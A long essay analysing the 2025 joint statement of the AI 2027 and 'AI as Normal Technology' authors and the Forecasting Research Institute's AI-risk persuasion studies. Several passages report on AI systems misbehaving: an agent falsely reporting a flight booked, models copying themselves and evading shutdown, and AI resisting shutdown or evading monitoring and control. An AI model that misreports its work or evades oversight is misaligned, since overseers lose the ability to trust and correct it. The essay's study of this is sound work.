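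Toner and colleagues describe four such models. In the *explosion* model, AI does a growing share of AI research, each gain helps with the next, and the speed-up grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. The *fizzle* model starts the same way, but research yields too little for its effort to sustain the loop, and capabilities level off early. In the *Amdahl's law* model, named after a rule from computer science, bottlenecks of the kind Narayanan described on *Limitless* persist. For example, AI might write all the code while people still had to invent the research programmes. In the *expanding pie* model, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Toner and colleagues took their diagrams of the last two models from a LinkedIn post by Kapoor.

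These models make nearly the same predictions for the early years. If AI takes over a third of the work of AI research and does it instantly, the other two thirds still takes as long as before, so research goes 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 times as fast. In the explosion model, the speed-up passes 1.5 on its way to 1,000, while under Amdahl's law it cannot exceed 1.5 unless AI learns to do more of the work. Someone who measured a speed-up of 1.5 could not tell which model was right, so Larsen and Kapoor could agree about the next few years while disagreeing about what comes after.

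Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the matter in advance, because each group can explain away apparent counterevidence. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame the software tools that connect the model to the computer and predict that the problem will vanish once developers improve them.

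The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing for it, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is.

### Two forecasts that depend on strong AGI

The first shared forecast is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. The five authors expect that when AI becomes good enough to do a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. If AI takes over part of AI research, they expect total progress to accelerate "but not dramatically so," because something else will become the bottleneck. They also expect AI to be mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and industries to hand tasks over slowly as they come to trust the systems and build new workflows around them.

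Read strictly, the forecast that AI will be normal until strong AGI conflicts with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an automated AI researcher raises algorithmic progress to 25 times its normal speed in August 2027. This dramatic speed-up would seem to come before strong AGI, since the system automates AI research, while strong AGI does virtually everything people do. A footnote addresses the conflict by giving Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's "more nuanced view" that AI will stop being normal as it gets close to strong AGI, possibly somewhat before. They think this more likely if a long time passes between AI matching top people in most jobs and matching them in nearly all. With the footnote, the forecast is only that AI will be normal until it is nearly as good as people at nearly everything.

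The word "normal" can also cover very large changes. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity as a normal technology, and Narayanan had told Cotra that companies were heading for a world in which chief executives leave strategy to AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects to the label for this reason, arguing that AI systems able to do this would have to think much as people do. If such a world counts as normal, AI could change the world a great deal before strong AGI without proving anyone wrong.

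The second forecast is that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful." In June Narayanan had asked why AI slightly better than humans would make the economy grow tenfold. In September he and Kapoor conceded only that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. By November he agreed that things "would not be normal at all" with AI that does virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. This may reflect a clearer definition rather than a change of mind, but it removes one point of dispute.

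They add two qualifications. If strong AGI came gradually, they think their framework could remain useful along the way, although no one can foresee or plan for the end point. They also regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so in their view the speed limit rules out building strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, draws the same contrast between the laboratory and the outside world when it compares the two April texts.

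The two forecasts leave open when, or whether, strong AGI will come. If AI is normal without strong AGI and abnormal with it, the chance of an abnormal decade is the chance of strong AGI within the decade. *AI 2027* puts that above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure, but suppose they would say 5%. Both camps could then agree on the two forecasts even though one thinks a radical break is at least ten times as likely as the other does.

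This is still useful because it shows that the camps mostly agree about what strong AGI would mean, and that most of their dispute is about whether it is coming soon. However, in their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their view that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact, partly because the concept is so imprecise. If they are right, the event that would refute them, strong AGI arriving soon, would have no clear date.

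### Test scores and real jobs

A benchmark, a standard test of what AI can do, *saturates* when AI systems match or beat expert humans on all of its tasks. The five authors expect most existing benchmarks to saturate in the next few years. They think that by 2027 or 2028 AI could saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which were leading models in 2025.

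The listed tests are demanding. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam consist of exam questions. In SWE-Bench, a model fixes reported problems in real software. RE-Bench tests research engineering, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks. The list also includes the first three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles meant to measure general intelligence. The authors also think a single AI system could do all this without special tuning for each test.

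Narayanan and Kapoor could sign this without compromising much, since they had written in September that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. They cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions they call "eerily accurate." Kokotajlo conceded to one of them on a podcast that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

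The two camps disagree about what a saturated benchmark would show. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these tests have poor *construct validity*, meaning that they do not measure what people take them to measure. An AI system could fix SWE-Bench problems better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This forecast extends to 2075, although they declined to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. The phrase "many jobs" is vague, however.

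Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is important, but they think it is smaller than the other camp does. They treat some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. HCAST is a set of software tasks for which the evaluation group METR measured how long human experts need.

The CSET report contains evidence for both positions. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. Benchmarks existed for the two lower rungs, but they knew of none for the upper two. Test makers also avoid "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people, because they are harder to grade. Perfect scores on the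 2025 benchmarks would therefore be strong evidence of engineering skill but weak evidence of the ability to decide what to research, which is roughly Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

But Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next, as some evidence of when it will reach the top. *AI 2027* uses RE-Bench in a similar way. Such indirect evidence is necessary because the upper rungs may produce hardly any data until shortly before full automation.

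### A flight to Paris in 2029

The authors expect AI to get very high test scores but think it will probably keep failing regularly at simple tasks. They write that "none of us would be that surprised" if, by the end of 2029, AI could not reliably shop online, file taxes, schedule meetings or book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

The authors compare AI systems with a human travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient departure time but won't book a trip to London by accident. An AI system may get distracted by an odd feature of the website, fail to book anything and then lie that it has finished. The authors attribute this to a long tail of rare errors, which "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem before answering, reduce but do not remove.

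An AI agent that books 98 flights out of 100 correctly, but reports success on the other two without buying a ticket, would get an excellent score on a flight-booking benchmark. A travel agent with the same record would soon be fired. The joint statement predicts that such a system will still be useful where a person can easily check the result, but that AI could remain unusable in 2029 where errors are costly and hard to catch.

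Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think developers will plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect fixes to take much longer. A reliable booking agent in 2032 would fit the first view far better than the second. One in 2029 would also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would not make the joint statement wrong, because all five said only that failure wouldn't surprise them much.

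The five authors say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it did in 2025. They say people will still do most jobs and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. The claim about science is not itself hedged, and events could refute it early. The authors don't say whether the "probably" in the statement's preceding sentence also covers it, which would give them more room for error.

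Narayanan and Kapoor's general view implies that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* camp agrees "only barely." Their medians for strong AGI were then 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Kokotajlo could not have signed in April 2025, because his median was then 2028, which implies at least even odds of strong AGI before 2029. The agreement was possible only because his median moved two years later. He and his colleagues attribute their later dates to events since April and improvements in their forecasting model, not to anything the other camp said.

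### At least as big as the internet

The fifth forecast, that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, has no date, and the authors admit that it is hard to make precise. They point out that people once needed a travel agent to book a flight and a bank branch to check an account, and that someone predicting the internet's effects in 1990 would have missed whole categories of change.

Neither camp concedes anything by making this forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* already classed the internet as a normal technology, and *AI 2027* predicts far more change than another internet would bring. The forecast does separate all five from people who think AI is mostly hype. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in September that their view could be called sceptical "only in the Silicon Valley bubble".

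The camps still disagree about what comes next. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think AI on the scale of the internet will lead very rapidly to a technology more important than any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion, as in their April essay, though they say that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. Machines now do vastly more physical work than all of humanity, yet people still have plenty to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, where people control the systems and decide how to use them.

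The comparison with physical work sums up their position well and also shows where it could fail. When machines took over lifting and digging, people moved to work that needed thought. If AI takes over the thinking too, people can move only to work that AI does worse or that others want a human to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be enough of this work, but strong AGI would, by definition, leave very little that AI does worse.

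### How much each wording commits the authors to

The authors use several grades of confidence, and a heading is sometimes worded more strongly than the text under it. In one heading, AI *will* be at least as big a deal as the internet, but in the text below, it only *could* be. In the section on benchmarks, the authors write that "most" will saturate in the next few years, but they call it only "possible" that AI will saturate *all* the benchmarks they list by name. The table runs from the weakest wording to the strongest.

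| Wording | Shared forecast | What it commits the authors to |
|---|---|---|
| "possible" | One AI system saturates every benchmark on the 2025 list by 2027 or 2028 | A chance worth mentioning; missing the date would not refute it |
| "possible" | AI remains unfit for settings that need high assurance in 2029 | The same |
| "could" | AI is at least as transformative as the internet | The same, with no date |
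| "none of us would be that surprised" | At the end of 2029, AI can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | More than a remote chance, perhaps one in ten or higher |
| "probably" | AI still regularly fails at simple tasks | More than 50% |
| "probably" | No strong AGI before 2029, and a world in early 2029 much like that of 2025 | More than 50% |
| "will" | Most existing benchmarks saturate in the next few years | Near certainty, though "the next few years" has no end date |
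| "will," if there is no strong AGI | AI remains a normal technology | Near certainty about what happens in a case whose chance they don't state |
| "would," if there is strong AGI within a decade | AI is not a normal technology | The same |

The two most concrete forecasts in the joint statement, about AI saturating the whole list by 2028 and about the flight to Paris, are also among the least risky. Both claim only that something is possible, so nobody can score them fairly. Success would count slightly in the statement's favor, but failure would count for almost nothing against it.

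Only the forecasts with "probably" could be checked and shown to be wrong, but the word hides most of the difference between the camps. A forecaster at 55% and another at 99% can both say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. If it doesn't, both will have been right, but the second will have earned much more credit. Percentages would have made the agreement look smaller and given readers more information.

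### The six policy points

The other six points concern policy, and the authors chose them because they make sense however fast AI advances. All five agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems and that tests often miss misalignment. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also say current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

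The joint statement says that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have better protection. It also recommends that governments build the expertise to follow the industry. It supports spreading AI through the economy, since use brings benefits and reveals weaknesses, but doesn't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible." Both sides agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, whether or not they expect it to happen.

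The joint statement went further on disclosure than the workshop had. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants generally favoured more openness but disagreed about making it compulsory. Strict rules might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share, which could reduce the informal contact that some participants with government experience valued.

The largest split is over whether people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor think so, and wrote in September that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that it is possible for weaker systems, but expect other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, which would make alignment essential for strong AGI.

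The point about critical systems covers only *current* AI, because the camps differ about later systems. A footnote says that the *AI 2027* authors might one day hand important decisions to AI, once someone had rigorously shown it to be aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, called AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" in their April essay. Oddly, the camp that fears AI more is the one open to this, but trusting an aligned system makes sense if alignment is the only protection that will last.

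### The AI 2027 side's critique

In the summer of 2025, a few months before signing, the *AI 2027* side set out its objections at length in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group called its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic." It expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that their calculations about its limits would be irrelevant. It then argued against six of their theses.

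The longest argument concerns diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that organisations predicting who might commit a crime or develop sepsis mostly use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied that the speed of diffusion depends on the most aggressive users, not the most careful ones. It cited the chatbot Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update two days before the project's members began writing. Millions of people kept consulting Grok after its return. The project also cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

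In September, Narayanan and Kapoor described the same profession very differently. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures may be right, since "clinical decisions" covers more than second opinions, but they show how differently two camps can describe the present when each picks its own measure.

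In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military, rather than doctors. The usual barriers to adoption hardly apply to AI companies, which face little regulation and know their own models well. Most of the economy could adopt AI slowly even if these three powerful adopters move quickly. This helps explain how Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen could agree in November that diffusion would "continue to be fairly gradual" across the economy, soon after their group had written that AI seemed to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Their agreement is still probably the largest concession either camp made in the joint statement.

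On speed limits, the critique compares teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, with driverless cars, which have taken decades. It attributes the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example, and argues that there is no reason to think AI must stay worse at this than people. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected in a comment that learners steer correctly without being able to say how, and may be connecting abilities that evolution gave them to a new machine. If so, teenagers are not starting from nothing, and their quick progress is weaker evidence of how fast AI could learn.

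The two sides came closest to a direct exchange over whether AI can greatly outperform people at forecasting. The AI Futures Project argued that every supposed human limit has been surpassed. In 1980 professional pundits looked like the best forecasters, then individual superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) did, and then teams of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this supports their view, because they count tools and training as part of human ability, so better tools improve human forecasting too. They also think that forecasting, unlike chess, involves a lot of unavoidable error, and that good teams with simple software already achieve most of the accuracy that is possible. Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare AI with a person alone or with a person using AI.

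The critique's discussion of control borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. Good passwords are enough against everyone else, but not against Mossad. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and access limits will likewise work against weak AI. Against a superintelligent opponent, it recommends making sure that one's own agents are not working for the enemy, as spy agencies do. The analogy is apt if such an opponent can exist, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

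The remaining two objections are about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, like an asteroid whose true chance of hitting the Earth may turn out to be zero, and had contrasted it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also recalled that in early 2020 many people dismissed a Covid pandemic because it required unproven assumptions. It argued that a crisis 25 or 50 years away would still deserve preparation now, as climate change did decades ago.

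Even so, the group called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies and only 25% opponents," because many of their policy recommendations matched its own. The two sides already agreed on most of the policy half of the joint statement before they drafted it.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide of 9 September 2025, but refused to go through the critique point by point. They felt that Alexander, whom they treated as its author, had mostly talked past them, and that they would probably do the same to him. They preferred moderated conversations because each side can ask naive questions and edit the result before anyone else sees it. They had done eight to ten of these in the past year.

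They also argued against looking for a position halfway between the two camps. Each worldview, they said, is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge." For the same reason, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. In the same post they announced that they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors.

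The joint statement lists what both forecasts predict. A middle ground would be a third forecast, for example that AI will transform the economy over fifteen years. The two positions are compatible because forecasts with different causes behind them can easily overlap for a while. So if either camp is likely to be entirely wrong, three years of shared predictions coming true would be very little evidence of which one.

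Their argument that mixtures are incoherent seems too strong, though. The fizzle model is a consistent mixture in which AI automates most of AI research, as Kokotajlo expects, and capabilities then level off. Narayanan and Kapoor say later in the guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader could coherently accept one and not the other. Someone who expects slow economic change but doubts that control without alignment will work holds a middle position.

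The five authors hoped that stating their agreements would help others understand where they differ and how confident they are. They also wanted policymakers to pass laws that make sense on either timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in September that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs, since even the easy measures will be hard to enact, and without those there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. The policy goal is the more convincing reason for publishing. Apart from the medians in one paragraph, the joint statement is too vague to show how confident the authors are.

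Two readers commented on the Asterisk page. One welcomed the agreement because it means people can no longer argue that all caution is pointless because experts disagree. The other called the effort admirable and asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had promised to keep working on measures of that kind, but the joint statement contains none.

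The second reader also described a case that neither conditional forecast handles well. Suppose that by 2027 AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research, including the coding and the experiments, while people still supply the new ideas. The reader asked whether AI would still be normal technology then, or whether this would be enough to start the intelligence explosion that *AI 2027* predicts. Under the first shared forecast, AI should still be normal, because human ideas would be the bottleneck. The *AI 2027* authors write in their footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, but they do not say how much of the work it would have to be doing by then.

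## Experiments that measured whether exchanging arguments changes forecasts

Before the joint statement, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried to measure which evidence would change opponents' minds about AI. The institute studies how well people predict events, and its researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters. In 2022 and 2023, it ran two studies in which opponents exchanged arguments and gave their probabilities before and after. No such record exists for the debates or the joint statement.

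The institute recruited its participants more than two years before the joint statement came out, and its main question was whether AI would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin it by 2100. It covered the pace of change as one part of that question, mostly by asking about economic growth. The results show how opponents behaved in a related dispute, so they apply to Kokotajlo and Narayanan only by analogy.

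### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields ranging from AI to synthetic biology. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published itself, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Asterisk article also wrongly describes all of the experts as AI experts.

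Participants worked in teams and went through four stages. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more ahead. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It also rewarded participants for predicting what the other group would forecast, reasoning that nobody could do this well without understanding the other side's best arguments. This provides a way to score questions about 2100, but it rewards people for understanding an argument whether or not they believe it.

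One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. (It usually grows by about 3%. At 15% a year it would double in five years.) Over four months of discussion, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's was 25% both before and after. The experts' median was five times the superforecasters' at the start and ten times at the end. Asterisk Magazine gives twelve times instead of ten, which doesn't follow from the medians it reports.

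Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither AI experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's forecasts of risk. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes some of the people who blamed the tournament's format. Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another saw comments and chat messages decline as the tournament went on.

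### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute designed its second study partly to test these complaints. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together under agreed rules to find out what divides them. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) presented the study in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal Risk Analysis.

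The study had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to put that chance above 10%. The institute began its search for this "concerned" group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

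Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The institute defined such a collapse as the world's population staying below a million, or its annual output staying below $1 trillion, for a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, where they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

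| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Much of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited events outside the study. GPT-4 had come out in March, and governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than these three had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth moved some probability from AI killing everyone to AI taking over, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

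The study had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without arguing, so the sceptics' arguments may not have caused the whole five-point drop. After the drop, the median concerned participant still thought a catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely as the median sceptic did.

### What one answer is worth

Most of the work was finding cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did.

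Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. They illustrate it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%.

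Alice's forecast if it doesn't must be about 15.7%, because her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average her current 20% (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20). Otherwise she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now.

The next step is to measure Alice's uncertainty. For a probability *p*, the usual formula is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero for someone who is sure and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 0.2173 at 20%, 0.2575 at 28% and 0.1887 at 15.7%. After Alice hears the answer, her uncertainty will on average be 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128. The value of the answer is the average reduction in her uncertainty, 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045.

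That is about 2% of the uncertainty she started with. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. The scale is demanding, since Alice's question scores only 2% even though its answer would move her forecast by eight points one way or four the other. It is still about as informative as the best questions the concerned group found.

Learning the answer to some questions would not change a given person's forecast. In an example the Forecasting Research Institute published with its data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Eve's forecast of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not the attack happened.

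The maximum possible value of information is small for people with very low forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of raising it to 1%, because a one in ten chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%. A consistent sceptic must therefore expect that almost nothing they hear will change their mind much. For this reason, Rosenberg and colleagues also report each score as a share of the maximum possible for that person. By that measure, each participant's own best question would remove about 5% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

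### Which questions mattered

The institute asked whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, but the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast of AI risk. More than half of the participants saw little connection between growth and AI risk, and several pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The median forecasts of risk also would not have changed with the answer to a question on whether AI would write several published review articles and several bestselling apps by itself. On a question about AI's coding ability, the two groups barely disagreed, with a median of 70% among the sceptics and 65% in the concerned group.

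The economy of the late 2020s may therefore not settle the larger argument. Two people can disagree about near-term growth, find out who was right, and have no reason to change their forecasts of catastrophe. This is less of a problem for the dispute between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, because growth is much closer to what they disagree about.

The most useful question for bringing opponents together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

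Even answering this question would do little to bring the pair in the middle of the ranking closer together. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would go up to only 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If nobody found them by 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

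Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. Their own measure, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at 5.35%. The study's best-known result, that a top near-term crux would close about 5% of the disagreement, is based on this measure.

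Even that one-point reduction depends on averaging the two people's estimates of how likely the finding is. Using Yael's 31.5% instead of the average leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, since each person's forecasts must average to their current one. The gap shrinks only if Blake is closer to right about how unlikely the finding is. The crux narrows the gap mainly because several years without the finding would reassure the concerned group. Sceptics would react more strongly to a positive finding, which would raise their median tenfold to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

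The second-best question by the same measure was whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI would drop a hundredfold within a single month by 2030. Both groups treated such a drop as a sign that AI was improving itself, one of Alexander's cruxes. The median sceptic gave the drop a 2% chance and the median concerned participant about 16%.

Other answers would push people further apart. The question that would do this most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the danger by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant who put the danger at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would not move either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

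For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people they agreed with would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming worried, and the concerned group from alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because of evidence, not conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, something has probably happened that would change yours too.

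### Problems with how the questions were defined

A question's wording can easily make it look less important than its subject. Both groups cared whether AI systems would seek resources or resist shutdown as a means to other goals, since doing so helps with almost any goal. But the median participant in each group would have learned nothing from finding out whether four peer-reviewed examples of this existed by 2030. Some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce. Wesley, a concerned participant, complained that the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless."

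The question about METR has a similar problem. James, a sceptic, noted that a model could have the three abilities "only barely", that having them doesn't mean using them to harm anyone, and that people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards. One reader of the published study could not tell how hard "replication" was meant to be. It might mean that surviving copies of a model can start new ones when someone deactivates a copy, or that a model can break into secured computing clusters and run there, which is much harder for a model that needs specialised hardware. People who expect dangerous AI will tend to imagine the more alarming ability, while sceptics will imagine a model that only technically qualifies, so the two groups may have forecast different events when answering the same question.

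Participants could also read the conditional questions in two ways. When asked how a new AI safety law would affect the risk, a forecaster might consider the law's effects or the circumstances in which governments would pass it. A law could reduce the danger and still be a sign of higher risk if governments passed it only after something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered the circumstances, so the answers show little about whether events such as a new law would themselves help.

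The institute asked participants twice how their forecasts would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting median. One concerned participant put the chance of extinction after such events at 90% and another at 6%. Conditional forecasts that change direction when people think for longer are a weak basis for ranking cruxes, and the researchers say that many of their rankings are not robust.

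### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, it ran a survey about several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
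|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The last row shows that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many of the sceptics did not consider themselves complacent, and one called even a 1% risk high.

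The two groups could agree without anyone changing their mind because, under the broader question, danger expected in the 2040s and danger expected in the 2400s counted as the same answer. The forecasts for distant centuries also deserve little weight. Most evidence on how well people forecast covers questions that resolve within two years, and participants in both groups stressed how speculative their answers were.

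The survey does show what the two groups still disagreed about. Nearly everyone expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

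Like Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, the sceptics accepted that powerful AI would be invented but doubted that it would spread quickly. They explained the delay of several centuries by saying that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with driverless cars, and that machines would take longer to become good at physical work than at thinking. They also put a 20% chance on society developing powerful AI but not deploying it widely, because of cost, deliberate decisions or other reasons, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

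The two groups disagreed most clearly about pace in their forecasts of economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. The lowest probability in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the groups' forecasts did not overlap.

Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean, this time within both groups. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no difference, so forecasters could agree completely about pace and still disagree about risk. Some thought explosive growth would be a sign that powerful AI had arrived and was dangerous. Others reasoned that if people were getting that much useful work out of AI, they must have learned to control it.

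### Why the arguments moved so few people

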